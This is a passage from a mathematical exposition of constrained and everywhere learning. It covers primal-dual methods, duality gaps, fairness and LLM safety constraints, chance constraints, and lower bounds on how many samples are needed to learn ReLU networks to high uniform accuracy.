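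$$R_0(\hat f)\le P^\star+\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_i(\hat f)\le c_i+\varepsilon\ \text{ for every constraint } i$$

The first condition is near-optimality and the second is near-feasibility. A PAC guarantee for $R_0$ supplies only a version of the first. (Their full definition also covers limits on individual inputs, which raise separate difficulties.)

The obvious learning rule is *constrained ERM*, which minimises the empirical overall risk among models whose empirical group risk is at most $c$. Suppose that uniform convergence holds for both losses, so that every empirical risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Near-feasibility follows in one line:

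$$R_1(\hat f)\le\hat R_1(\hat f)+\varepsilon\le c+\varepsilon$$

The classical proof of near-optimality uses the fact that $\hat f$ has an empirical risk no larger than that of the best model $f^*$. With constraints, this step can fail because the best feasible model often has a group risk of exactly $c$. An unlucky sample can then put its empirical group risk slightly above $c$, so that constrained ERM excludes it.

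Chamon and Ribeiro state that constrained ERM succeeds whenever the class is PAC learnable, with a sample size proportional to $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ for VC dimension $d$, the same as without constraints. Their proof does not account for the excluded model. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which this omission matters. The example has two models and two constraints, and the better model meets both constraints with no slack. The same sampling error enters both constraints with opposite signs, so any nonzero error makes the better model appear to violate one of them. Constrained ERM therefore picks the worse model with probability 1, at twice the loss, however large the sample.

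The cure is to loosen the limit on the records to $c+\varepsilon$. Then $f^*$ always passes, the classical argument goes through, and the chosen model satisfies

$$R_0(\hat f)\le P^\star+2\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_1(\hat f)\le c+2\varepsilon$$

So the 2020 conclusion that average constraints do not make a class harder to learn still holds, under a slightly different rule. Chamon and colleagues are less satisfied with this change because they also want the learner's risk not to fall far below $P^\star$, and a looser limit admits models that achieve lower risk by violating the original limit. They add that tight estimates of the necessary slack are rarely available.

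A hospital that cannot tolerate any excess can tighten the limit. With a million models and 10,000 records for each of the two averages, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.030. Requiring at most 7% error on the records then guarantees at most 10% among future patients over 90, with 95% confidence. The tighter limit weakens the guarantee on overall error, which now compares the chosen model with the best one whose true group error is at most 4%, if the class contains such a model.

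If the hospital has only 500 records of patients over 90, $\varepsilon$ for the group is about 0.135, and a model that meets the 10% limit on those records could have a true error rate of 23.5%.

### Multipliers and the primal-dual algorithm

With a million models, constrained ERM can test each one. With a neural network it has to search, and even finding a feasible network can be hard, since gradient descent lowers a loss without keeping a second quantity under a limit. The standard way round this is the *Lagrangian*,

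$$\hat L(f,\mu)=\hat R_0(f)+\mu\,\big(\hat R_1(f)-c\big),\qquad\mu\ge0$$

where $\mu$ is the *multiplier*. For a fixed $\mu$ this is a penalised loss. The difference is that $\mu$ may now change in response to the model. If $f$ breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising $\mu$ makes the Lagrangian as large as one likes. If $f$ meets the limit, the largest value is at $\mu=0$, which leaves just $\hat R_0(f)$. Minimising over $f$ after maximising over $\mu$ therefore gives back the constrained problem.

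The *dual problem* reverses the order: for each $\mu$, find the model that minimises $\hat L$, then choose the $\mu$ for which this minimum is largest. This is easier, because the inner step is ordinary ERM with a penalty and the outer step is a concave maximisation with one variable per constraint. The *primal-dual algorithm* of Chamon and colleagues solves it by repetition:

1. Start with $\mu=0$.
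2. Train a model to minimise $\hat L(f,\mu)$, at least approximately.
3. Measure by how much the model exceeds the limit, $s=\hat R_1(f)-c$.
4. Replace $\mu$ by $\mu+\eta s$, or by 0 if that is negative, where $\eta$ is a step size. Return to step 2.

In the one-parameter problem with $\eta=5$, the first round has no penalty and gives $t=1$. The excess is 0.96, so the multiplier rises to 4.8. The next solution, $t\approx0.172$, is under the limit, so the multiplier starts to fall. Over further rounds it settles at 4, the weight that the penalty method needed in advance, and the solution settles at $t=0.2$.

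The final multiplier also measures how quickly the best main loss falls as the limit loosens. Loosening the limit from 0.04 to 0.05 lowers that loss from 0.64 to about 0.603, a drop close to four times the change in the limit. A multiplier of zero means that loosening the limit slightly would not noticeably lower the best main loss.

In practice, people usually update the multiplier during training instead of training to completion before each update. This saves computation, but the convergence proof no longer applies. Chamon and colleagues trained an image classifier this way, with a limit on its average loss on deliberately altered images. The multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5, so it is hard to see how anyone could have chosen a single weight that worked as well. However, training this way took two to five times as many passes through the data as training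 on altered images alone.

### The duality gap

Reversing the order of minimisation and maximisation can change the answer. With models A, B and C from the table, the constrained problem has the value 12%, from model C, while the dual has a maximum of about 11.67%, at $\mu=1/3$. This difference, the *duality gap*, arises for the same reason that no fixed weight selects C. The algorithm keeps switching between A, which breaks the limit, and B, which meets it by more than necessary.

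The hospital could achieve the value of 11.67% by using A for a random third of patients and B for the rest. The error rate among the over-90s would then be exactly 10%. A rich enough class can achieve nearly the same result without randomness, through a single model that behaves like A on some inputs and like B on others. This is why a large neural network can have a small duality gap even though its training problem is far from convex.

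Chamon and Ribeiro proved a version of this for convex losses. The 2021 paper extends it to non-convex losses in classification, provided that no single input has positive probability within a class and that the blended models can be cut and pasted between regions of the input space. If $\hat D^\star$ is the value of the dual computed from data, then with high probability

$$|P^\star-\hat D^\star|\le(1+\Delta)(M\nu+\zeta)$$

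Here $\zeta$ is the margin from uniform convergence, $\nu$ measures how closely the class can imitate blends of its own models, $M$ limits how fast the loss changes with the model's output, and $\Delta$ is the size of the multipliers. For losses between 0 and 1, $\Delta$ is at most $1/\xi$ if some model beats every limit by $\xi$, with an allowance for $M\nu$. If the class can barely meet the limits, with a best available slack of 0.01 for example, the ceiling on $\Delta$ is 100 and the bound may be worthless.

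The theorem's guarantee for the algorithm's last round covers only the value of the Lagrangian. Chamon and colleagues state that the final model need not be near-optimal or even approximately feasible. Their guarantee for a model applies to one drawn at random from all the rounds, with its risk averaged over the draw. In the three-model example, the hospital would get model A, with its 30% error among the over-90s, in about one draw in three. A test on held-out patients would expose this, and skipping it seems unwise.

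### An experiment on predicted reoffending

COMPAS is a data set of criminal defendants that researchers often use to study fairness. Chamon and colleagues trained a logistic classifier on 80% of it to predict who would reoffend, as measured by later arrests. Without constraints, the classifier's test accuracy was 68.5%. It predicted reoffending for 38.4% of all defendants in the test set, but for 52.2% of African-American defendants and 24.1% of white ones.

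They then required that the predicted rate in each of four racial groups exceed the overall predicted rate by at most one percentage point. Such a rate is the average of a yes-or-no indicator, so it fits the framework, but the indicator jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient. For training, they replaced it with a smooth S-shaped curve. Their proof of near-optimality for this case also assumes that predictions stay away from the jump. They trained for 1,000 passes through the data and updated the multipliers after each pass.

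The overall predicted rate, now 38.9%, and the accuracy barely changed. The rate for white defendants rose to 39.8%. The rate for African-American defendants fell to 1.5 points above the average, half a point over the limit. Near-feasibility allows this kind of excess on new data.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how accurate the arrest records are. The recorded reoffending rate for African-American defendants was 52.3%, almost exactly what the unconstrained model predicted, but Chamon and colleagues suspect that the way the data were collected inflates that figure. The constraint also changed which group benefits from mistakes. Among defendants who went on to reoffend, the unconstrained model more often missed white defendants, while the constrained model more often missed African-American defendants. This could happen because the requirement applied to predicted rates and not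 to error rates within each group, and a hospital that constrains one average can shift others in the same way.

### Average safety in language models

Developers commonly fine-tune a language model to score well on helpfulness, as judged by a second model trained on human comparisons. They can score safety in the same way and require a minimum average score. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) studies problems of this form, in which a model should maximise a main reward while meeting constraints on secondary measures.

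The duality gap is less of a worry here, because a language model already draws its answers at random. If it could represent any distribution over answers, the problem would be convex. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give the solution for a fixed multiplier $\lambda$: multiply the starting model's probability of each answer by

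$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\text{helpfulness}+\lambda\cdot\text{safety}}{\beta}\Big)$$

and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The search is then over the single number $\lambda$, a reduction that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses to impose a limit on average harm when the model is answering.

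One family of methods computes $\lambda$ once from this ideal solution and then trains the network with it. But a real network may be unable to reach the ideal, as Li and colleagues point out, so the computed $\lambda$ may not suit it. Other methods alternate between training the network and updating the multiplier. Training almost to completion before each update takes a lot of computation, so many of these methods take only a few training steps between updates.

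Alternating has its own weakness, because the standard guarantees apply to an average over rounds, while developers deploy the last model. Li and colleagues show the problem with a simple game in which one player chooses $x$ to maximise $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimise it. The solution is $x=y=0$. If both players follow their gradients with step size $\alpha$, they circle the solution, and their distance from it grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$ at every step. With $\alpha=0.1$, the distance is about 145 times as large after 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues damp the circling by correcting each update with a prediction of the next gradient. They prove that the last round then converges to the solution for ideal policies, and to somewhere near it for real networks.

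Even a perfectly converged model meets only the limit its developers wrote down. If they require an average gain of 5 in safety score, a model whose score rises by 6 on 99% of prompts and falls by 20 on the other 1% meets the requirement, because its average gain is 5.74.

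## A limit that must hold for every input

A developer can rule out such a model by limiting the loss of safety on each prompt instead of on average. In the same way, the hospital could require that no patient's loss exceed $c$. Boero and colleagues call learning under such a limit *everywhere learning*. Write $\ell_0$ for the loss that the hospital wants to keep small and $\ell_1$ for the loss that it limits. The problem is then

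$$P^\star=\min_{f\in F}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_0(f(x),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_1(f(x),y)\le c\ \text{ for almost every }(x,y)$$

The objective is still an average, but the limit must now hold for every input. This change matters most when there are several limits. A model can meet average limits on both delay and error while serving no patient acceptably, if it answers too slowly for half of them and too inaccurately for the other half.

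Requirements of equal treatment often take this form. Chamon and Ribeiro trained a small neural network to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, and required that its output for each person barely change when they switched that person's recorded gender. This limit reduced the share of the test set whose prediction changed with the switch from about 8% to about 0.1%. Limiting the average change instead, to half the per-person limit, reduced the share to 0.2%, so applying the limit to each person gained little in this easy case.

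### What the records can enforce

The natural learning rule minimises the average loss on the records among the models that keep $\ell_1$ within $c$ on every record. In one respect this is easier than limiting an average. An unlucky sample can make the best feasible model appear to break an average limit. But a model that meets the limit for almost every patient also meets it, with probability 1, on every record, so the best feasible model $f^*$ is always among the candidates. If uniform convergence holds with margin $\varepsilon$ for the objective and for the violation indicator, the classical argument gives

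$$R_0(\hat f)\le P^\star+2\varepsilon$$

$$\Pr\big(\ell_1(\hat f(x),y)>c\big)\le\varepsilon$$

The learned model is thus at least nearly as good as the best feasible one, and it breaks the limit for few patients. Boero and colleagues prove this in an appendix but consider the result incomplete. The learned model's risk can be far below $P^\star$ because the model lowers its risk by breaking the limit where there are no records, and this gap can persist with any realistic amount of data.

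### A dose that every patient must tolerate

Their counterexample has a single number $\theta$ to learn. One can think of $\theta$ as a dose that the hospital gives to everyone, with 1 as the most effective dose, and of $x$ as the largest dose that a patient tolerates, somewhere between 0 and 1. The problem is

$$\min_\theta\ (\theta-1)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\le x\ \text{ for almost every }x$$

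Suppose that tolerances reach all the way down to 0, so that any positive dose is too much for some small share of patients. The only acceptable choice is then $\theta=0$, and $P^\star=1$. The hospital, however, sees only $n$ patients. It chooses the largest dose that all of them tolerate, which is the smallest tolerance in the records, $x_{\min}$. Its objective value is $(1-x_{\min})^2$, which falls short of the true optimum by

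$$1-(1-x_{\min})^2=2x_{\min}-x_{\min}^2$$

Uniform convergence holds for every quantity in this problem. The objective does not depend on the patient, so its average over the records equals its expectation. The average constraint loss $\theta-x$ differs from its expectation by the error in the average tolerance, which is the same for every $\theta$ and shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The violation indicators are thresholds on a line, a class with VC dimension 1.

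The size of the gap nevertheless depends on how often very low tolerances occur. If tolerances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest of $n$ is typically about $1/n$, and the gap shrinks at the same rate. Now suppose instead that the share of patients with a tolerance below $x$ is

$$F(x)=e^{1-1/x}$$

Half of all patients then tolerate a dose of 0.59 or more. Only one in a thousand has a tolerance below 0.126, and only one in a million has a tolerance below 0.0675. The smallest tolerance in the records typically lies near the point where $F(x)=1/n$, which gives these values:

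| Records | Gap, even spread | Gap, $F(x)=e^{1-1/x}$ | Patients over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.24 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 0.000002 | 0.13 | 1 in a million |
| 1 billion | 0.000000002 | 0.09 | 1 in a billion |

For the second distribution, the gap shrinks roughly as $2/\ln n$. Bringing it down to 0.01 would take about $10^{86}$ records.

Violations remain rare. The share of patients whose tolerance is below the chosen dose averages $1/(n+1)$ for every continuous distribution, so the last column applies to both cases. However, convergence to the true constrained optimum fails. With a million records, the hospital's dose has a value of 0.87 and harms one patient in a million, while the best dose that harms nobody has a value of 1.

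Boero and colleagues conclude that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. A different learning rule would not help. Suppose that at one hospital all tolerances lie between 0.5 and 1, so the best dose is 0.5, with a value of 0.25. A second hospital has the same kind of patients, except that one in $100n$ has a tolerance spread between 0 and 0.5. Its best dose is 0, with a value of 1. About 99% of samples of size $n$ from the second hospital contain none of these rare patients, so they look just like samples from the first. Any rule must then choose the same dose for both hospitals, and no dose has a value within 0.3 of both 0.25 and 1. Since this construction works for every $n$, no sample size is enough for all distributions.

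Outside knowledge would help. A hospital that knew from pharmacology that tolerances can reach 0 would need no records. Robust optimisation similarly has the user specify the set of possible inputs instead of learning it from data.

### One-sided and two-sided optimality

Chamon and Ribeiro had concluded in 2020 that limits on individual inputs make a class no harder to learn. Their theorem is compatible with the counterexample because the two papers define success differently. The 2020 definition asks for a risk that is not much higher than the optimum, $R_0(\hat f)\le P^\star+\varepsilon$. Boero and colleagues ask for a risk that is close to the optimum from both sides:

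$$|R_0(\hat f)-P^\star|\le\varepsilon$$

Chamon and colleagues had already adopted this two-sided condition in 2021, but only for limits on averages.

Ordinary PAC learning doesn't need to distinguish the one-sided condition from the two-sided one, because no model in the class has a risk below the minimum. Under a constraint, a model that breaks the limit can have a lower risk than any model that satisfies it. Every dose the hospital might choose from its records has a value below 1, so its choice always satisfies the one-sided condition, but the two-sided condition may still be impossible to meet.

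The counterexample does contradict a claim in the 2020 paper. Chamon and Ribeiro also bound from both sides, at the ordinary rate, the distance between the true value of the dual problem and the value computed from data. For the dose problem with a million records, their formula gives a bound of about 0.005 with 95% confidence, but the actual distance is about 0.13. Their proof assumes that the learned model cannot have a lower risk than the true solution. That would follow if the model met the limit for almost every patient, but the model may meet the limit only on the records. The upper half of their bound is unaffected.

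A hospital that wants good average performance and rare violations gets both from the one-sided result. The two-sided condition matters when somebody, such as a regulator, needs to know how much benefit the hospital would lose by protecting every patient. An estimate from the data would understate this loss, and the records would show no sign of the error. The two-sided definition is no stricter about violations, since both definitions let the model break the limit for a share $\varepsilon$ of patients.

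### Sensitivity divided by probability

The Lagrangian has a single multiplier when the limit applies to an average, but a multiplier $\lambda(x,y)$ for every patient when the limit applies to each one. In the second case, the training algorithm stores one multiplier for each record.

Boero and colleagues explain slow convergence by splitting this multiplier into two quantities. Take a small region $A$ of similar patients. Let $s(A)$ be its *sensitivity*, the rate at which the best objective value falls as the hospital loosens the limit for the patients in $A$, and let $P(A)$ be the region's probability. The optimal multiplier is the ratio

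$$\lambda^*=\frac{s(A)}{P(A)}$$

It is large where the limit strongly influences the solution but patients are rare. These regions cause trouble because a sample in effect loosens the limit wherever it has no records.

In the dose problem, loosening the limit by a small $u$ for the patients with the lowest tolerance lets the dose rise from 0 to $u$. The objective then falls from 1 to $(1-u)^2$, a drop of about $2u$. Loosening the limit only for other patients changes nothing. The sensitivity of 2 therefore comes entirely from $x=0$, where the probability is zero, so the ratio has no upper bound.

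If a nonzero share $p$ of patients tolerated no dose at all, the multiplier for those patients would be finite, at $2/p$. If they made up 10% of patients, the multiplier would be 20, and a hundred records would almost certainly include at least one of them. If they made up 0.01%, it would be 20,000, and the hospital would need about 30,000 records for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

If the multiplier never exceeds some bound $\gamma$, then $s(A)\le\gamma P(A)$ for every region, so a region that is too rare to appear in the records cannot matter much. Boero and colleagues prove that the dual problem's value, computed from data, then converges at the ordinary rate. With $\zeta_0$ and $\zeta$ for the uniform-convergence margins of the objective and the constraint loss,

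$$|D^\star-\hat D^\star|\le2\zeta_0+\gamma\zeta$$

with high probability. The Lagrangian contains the average of $\lambda^*\ell_1$. When $\lambda^*$ is at most $\gamma$, this product is itself a bounded loss, so the classical theory applies to it with a margin at most $\gamma$ times as wide. Without a bound, a few patients whom the sample misses could contribute most of the average. Since margins usually shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, a bound ten times as high requires a hundred times as many records for the same precision.

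For convex problems, the result carries over to the learned model, whose risk is within $3\zeta_0+\gamma\zeta$ of $P^\star$ on either side. For neural networks, the duality gap adds an error that more data does not remove. Under this kind of limit, the bound on that gap is small only if the network can closely approximate blends of its own models at almost every input, not just on average. Models trained through the dual problem have a weaker guarantee. At least one minimiser of the final Lagrangian is nearly optimal and rarely breaks the limit, but training may return a different one.

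The bound on the multiplier is sufficient but not necessary. When tolerances are spread evenly, all the sensitivity is still concentrated at a point of probability zero, yet the gap shrinks as $1/n$, faster than the theorem guarantees for bounded multipliers. The hospital also cannot check the condition directly, because $\lambda^*$ depends on the unknown distribution.

The multipliers on the records are still informative. In the income experiment, almost 96% of them were zero at the end of training, so the limit affected the solution through only about 4% of the individuals. People who were non-white, born outside the United States or married were overrepresented among the fifth of individuals with the largest multipliers. Chamon and Ribeiro infer that the network had to overcome other prejudices that were correlated with gender. An average limit has one multiplier for everyone, so it could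 not have been used to identify these people.

### What clipping gives up

Where the multipliers have no natural bound, Boero and colleagues impose one by *clipping*: any multiplier that would rise above $\gamma$ during training stays at $\gamma$. They prove that this is the dual of a relaxed problem, in which the model may exceed the limit on any input but pays $\gamma$ for each unit of average excess. The relaxed problem is therefore equivalent to

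$$\min_{f\in F}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_0(f(x),y)+\gamma\max(\ell_1(f(x),y)-c,\,0)\big]$$

The relaxed objective is again the average of a single loss, so the ordinary rate returns. It is also a penalty with a fixed weight, but it improves on a weighted sum of two risks because it penalises only the excess over the limit, so good results for some patients cannot offset violations for others. In convex problems, if the true multipliers never exceed $\gamma$, the relaxed problem has the same solution as the original.

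If they exceed it, the hospital gives up the original requirement. In the dose problem with $F(x)=e^{1-1/x}$ and $\gamma=100$, setting the derivative of the relaxed objective to zero gives $F(\theta)=2(1-\theta)/\gamma$, so the dose is about 0.195. That is too high for about 1.6% of patients, and more records do not lower this share. The unclipped rule converges slowly, but with a million records its dose is too high for about one patient in a million. Raising $\gamma$ to 10,000 lowers the 1.6% to about 0.02% but makes the constraint's part of the margin a hundred times as wide.

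Relaxing the limit on a few inputs can help when the data contain errors. If the limit must hold for every input, a single record with a wrong diagnosis could distort the whole model or leave no feasible model. Boero and colleagues give a milder example, in which they fit a polynomial to noisy samples of a sine wave and limit the error at every sample. Capping the multipliers at 1.3 relaxed the limit at a small fraction of the samples and produced a smoother curve that was closer to the true sine wave.

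### An experiment with agent workflows

Boero and colleagues tested the method on FLORA-Bench, a benchmark for predicting whether a team of language-model agents will solve a task. Each input pairs a programming problem with a workflow, a graph whose nodes are agents with their prompts and whose edges show how information flows between them. The label is 1 if the workflow solved the problem and 0 if not. The problems come from the MBPP and HumanEval collections, with considerably fewer training examples from HumanEval. The predictor combines a graph neural network with a network that encodes text.

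The loss was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Boero and colleagues minimised its average and also limited it on every example. They compared plain ERM, the unclipped method and a version clipped at $\gamma=1$, with ten random seeds for each. Relative to ERM, the clipped version changed the test results as follows:

| Source of problems | Loss | Accuracy |
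|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −11.2% | +10.0% |
| MBPP | +41.1% | −0.7% |

The large rise in loss on MBPP reduced accuracy only slightly because the loss on most of those examples was low enough to rise without changing the prediction. For instance, if the probability of the correct label falls from 95% to 93%, the loss rises by over 40% but the prediction stays the same. Boero and colleagues consider this a good trade-off because very low losses on examples the model already gets right have little practical value. The trade-off is worse for someone who uses the probabilities themselves, for example to rank workflows that all seem likely to succeed.

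The multipliers were larger on HumanEval examples, as the theory predicts for a rare source. The unclipped method also shortened the upper tail of the losses, and nearly all of its test examples had a loss below 1.5. A loss of 1.5 means the model gives the correct label a probability of 22%, so an example can have a loss below 1.5 and still get the wrong prediction.

The experiment is a modest test of a requirement that must hold for every input. It covers one prediction task with problems from two sources, and "nearly all" describes a sample of test examples. The only baseline is plain ERM, so the experiment does not show whether giving HumanEval examples more weight would have worked as well. The clipped version is also close to ERM. With $\gamma=1$ and the same loss in both roles, the relaxed problem is to minimise an average in which any loss above the limit counts twice. Because $P^\star$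 is unknown for this task, the results cannot confirm the theorems about convergence to it.

In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) fine-tuned language models with the same kind of limit on individual training examples. The limits covered safety in instruction following, preferences in function calling and length in re-ranking. Their method learns how far to relax the limit on each example, with a penalty for relaxation that the user sets. It reduced the worst violations and largely preserved performance. That result is more relevant than an average score to a developer worried about a few prompts that make the model unsafe, but the method still relaxes the limit on some inputs.

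### Allowing a stated share of violations

*Chance-constrained optimisation* makes the exceptions explicit. The hospital states a share $\varepsilon$ of patients for whom the model may break the limit, and the requirement becomes

$$\Pr\big(\ell_1(f(x),y)\le c\big)\ge1-\varepsilon$$

Boero and colleagues describe everywhere learning as the limiting case $\varepsilon=0$. They consider a positive $\varepsilon$ natural in applications such as choosing an investment portfolio, where a small probability of violation is part of the model.

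Engineers often handle such problems with the *scenario approach*, which draws $N$ random cases and finds the best solution that meets the limit in all of them. This is the same rule that the hospital applied to its records. Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, give the standard guarantee for convex problems with $d$ adjustable numbers. With confidence $1-\beta$, the solution breaks the limit with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once

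$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta$$

The left-hand side is the probability that fewer than $d$ of the $N$ cases fall in a region of probability $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.1\%$ and 95% confidence, a problem with one adjustable number needs 2,995 cases, and one with eleven, like the hospital's linear rule, needs about 17,000. The guarantee holds for any distribution, and for some problems it cannot be improved. In the dose problem, for example, the probability that more than a share $\varepsilon$ of patients get too high a dose is exactly $(1-\varepsilon)^N$ for every continuous distribution.

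A hospital that accepts violations for 1% of patients can do better than the scenario rule. Under $F(x)=e^{1-1/x}$, the largest dose that 99% of patients tolerate is about 0.178, with an objective value of 0.675. The rule based on a million records gives a dose of 0.0675, with a value of 0.87, which is far more cautious than the hospital asked for. The hospital can fix this by discarding the 10,000 lowest tolerances before choosing the dose. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues point out that in problems with many adjustable numbers, finding the best cases to discard is generally computationally intractable.

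Earlier work on the scenario approach also encountered the obstacle that Boero and colleagues describe. Wang and Jungers (2022) note in *Probabilistic guarantees on the objective value for the scenario approach* that a bound on the probability of violations does not by itself bound the distance to the optimum for all cases. They prove that in a convex problem with $d$ adjustable numbers, some set of $d$ cases determines that optimum to any desired accuracy. In the dose problem, a single patient is enough, but that patient must have almost no tolerance.

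Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues bound this distance by further assuming that the constraint changes only gradually between similar cases and that every ball of radius $r$ around a possible case has probability at least $g(r)$, where $g$ is a known function. In the dose problem, the probability within $r$ of zero tolerance is $r$ for the even spread and $e^{1-1/r}$ for the other distribution, which is why the table shows fast convergence for the first and slow convergence for the second. For $k$ measurements, $g(r)$ is at best of the order of $r^k$, so the number of samples needed for a given precision grows exponentially with $k$. If the hospital's ten measurements each run from 0 to 1, the hospital needs on the order of ten billion records to have one within 0.1 of whichever patient determines the optimum.

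## Recovering a function accurately at every point

Unlike the hospital, which has to work with whatever records arrive, an engineer can often choose the data. Suppose an engineer has a simulator that takes an hour to compute the peak stress in a turbine blade from $d$ design parameters, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The engineer wants a neural network that gives the same answer in a millisecond. The simulator's answers contain no noise, and the engineer can run it on any design. The network $\hat f$ must stay within $\varepsilon$ of the true function $u$ at every design, because a program that uses it to search for the best blade will tend to pick designs whose stress the network underestimates. A face-recognition lock needs the same kind of accuracy, since an intruder can choose the input.

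### Average and maximum error

Write $e(x)=|\hat f(x)-u(x)|$ for the error at $x$. There are three common ways to sum it up in one number:

$$\|e\|_{L^1}=\int e(x)\,dx,\qquad \|e\|_{L^2}=\Big(\int e(x)^2\,dx\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \|e\|_{L^\infty}=\max_x\,e(x)$$

The $L^1$ norm of the error is its average size over evenly spread inputs. The $L^2$ norm gives large errors more weight, and least-squares training is meant to make it small. The $L^\infty$ norm is the maximum error, ignoring any set of inputs with total probability zero. Mathematicians also call it the uniform norm, where "uniform" means over inputs rather than over models. A small maximum error guarantees a small average error, but not the other way round.

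In *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a 22-layer network on 1,000 random samples of the curve $\log(\sin(50x)+2)+\sin(5x)$. Its average error was 0.0028 and its maximum error was 0.19, about 68 times as large. The error can be at least half that maximum on no more than 3% of the input range, because otherwise the average would be higher.

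The samples contained enough information to recover the curve much more accurately. The widest gap between 1,000 random points is typically about 0.007, and the curve bends so little that a straight line across such a gap is never off by more than about 0.015. The large error therefore came from how the network was fitted. But some target functions can cause large errors that no training method can prevent.

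### A spike between the samples

Suppose the engineer has 15 parameters and has run the simulator 32,767 times. Cutting each parameter's range in half divides the space of designs into $2^{15}=32{,}768$ boxes, so at least one box contains no run, even though it spans half of every range. In general, $m$ runs over $d$ parameters leave an empty box whose sides are about $m^{-1/d}$ of each parameter's range, whichever designs the engineer chooses to run.

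A small network can be zero everywhere outside such a box and have a spike inside it. Berner and colleagues study ReLU networks, whose layers compute weighted sums and replace negative results with zero, an operation written $\rho(t)=\max(0,t)$. With a single input, the function

$$\tfrac12\,\rho(x-y+w)-\rho(x-y)$$

is zero up to $y-w$, rises to $w/2$ at $y$, and falls below zero beyond $y+w$. With $d$ inputs, the second layer adds up one such function per input and subtracts $(d-1)w/2$. No term exceeds $w/2$, so the total is positive only where every term is positive, which means within $w$ of the centre in every coordinate. Replacing negative values with zero leaves a spike in a small box. Later layers can amplify it. With 45 neurons per layer and coefficients of 2, each one can multiply the height by 90.

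If every run returns zero, $u$ could be this spike or the same spike upside down. Any network the engineer trains on those zeros will be wrong by at least the spike's height for one of the two. Limits on the coefficients also limit the slope, so a narrower spike must be lower, and the unavoidable error shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/d}$. With 15 inputs, halving this error takes nearly 33,000 times as many runs. The spike affects the average error much less, because it fills only about $1/m$ of the space.

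Berner and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. Suppose the engineer knows that $u$ is itself a ReLU network with $d$ inputs, $L\ge3$ layers of up to $3d$ neurons, and coefficients between $-c$ and $c$. Any algorithm that guarantees a maximum error of $\varepsilon$ for every such $u$ needs at least

$$m\ge\Big(\frac{\Omega}{32\,d\,\varepsilon}\Big)^{d},\qquad \Omega=\frac{c^L(3d)^{L-1}}{48}$$

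samples, however much computing time it has.

### The bound in numbers

For $\varepsilon=1/1024$, the right-hand side simplifies to $\big(2c^L(3d)^{L-2}\big)^d$. For a network with 15 inputs, 7 layers and coefficients up to 2, this is about $10^{160}$ samples, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe, even though the network has only about 11,000 coefficients.

A number of samples polynomial in $d$ is enough for a small $L^2$ error. A finite set of $M$ networks can approximate the whole class to any given accuracy, and $\ln M$ grows only in proportion to the number of weights and layers. The margin for an average depends on $M$ only through $\ln M$, as with the hospital's million models.

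The figure of $10^{160}$ is so high largely because networks in this class can output values up to about 17 trillion, which makes an error of 1/1024 an extreme demand. Another version of the theorem requires the squares of the weights in each layer to add up to at most $c^2$, with the same limit on the biases. With the other values unchanged, the bound then falls to about $7\times10^{15}$ samples, which is still out of reach if each sample takes an hour. For an accuracy of 0.01, it falls to only 5 samples. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that, under stronger regularisation, the exponential growth shows only at very small $\varepsilon$.

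### Why adaptive sampling does not help

Choosing each run based on earlier results, as active learning does, does not guarantee that the engineer will find the spike. It helps when the results contain clues, but here every run outside the spike returns zero, wherever the spike is. Until a run lands in the spike, the engineer tries the same sequence of designs as for a function that is zero everywhere, and that sequence also leaves a box empty.

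Choosing designs at random does not help much either. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, give a short proof. Put a box of half-width $\tfrac14m^{-1/d}$ around each of the $m$ samples. Together the boxes cover at most

$$m\cdot\big(\tfrac12m^{-1/d}\big)^d=2^{-d}$$

of the space, which is never more than half. A spike of that half-width at a random position therefore escapes all the samples at least half the time. Randomness can lower the expected error only by a constant factor.

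Measuring derivatives doesn't reveal the spike, because the derivatives are also zero wherever the function is flat. Berner and colleagues point out that their bound therefore covers physics-informed networks, which learn from a differential equation evaluated at sample points. It also limits attackers who try to copy a company's model by querying it, at least if they need the copy to be accurate everywhere.

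### The matching upper bound

Knowing that a function changes slowly helps with regions that the samples miss, but using this knowledge can take a very large number of simulator runs. If $u$ changes by at most $S$ per unit of distance (its *Lipschitz constant*), the engineer can divide the space into $K^d$ equal boxes, run the simulator at the centre of each, and use that answer for the whole box. Every design is within $\sqrt d/(2K)$ of a centre, so the maximum error is at most $S\sqrt d/(2K)$.

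The limits on a network's coefficients also limit $S$, so this crude method works for the networks in the theorem. Its error shrinks as $m^{-1/d}$ and depends on $c$ and $L$, both in the same way as the lower bound, but the two bounds depend differently on $d$. For the example with 15 inputs, the upper bound is about $10^{243}$ samples and the lower bound is $10^{160}$. Berner and colleagues call the upper bound "merely of academic interest" when the lower one is already intractable. The gap matters more in the version with limited squares, where the bounds for an accuracy of 0.01 are 5 and about $10^{70}$ samples, so the theorems do not settle whether the engineer's problem is feasible.

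### Functions that samples determine everywhere

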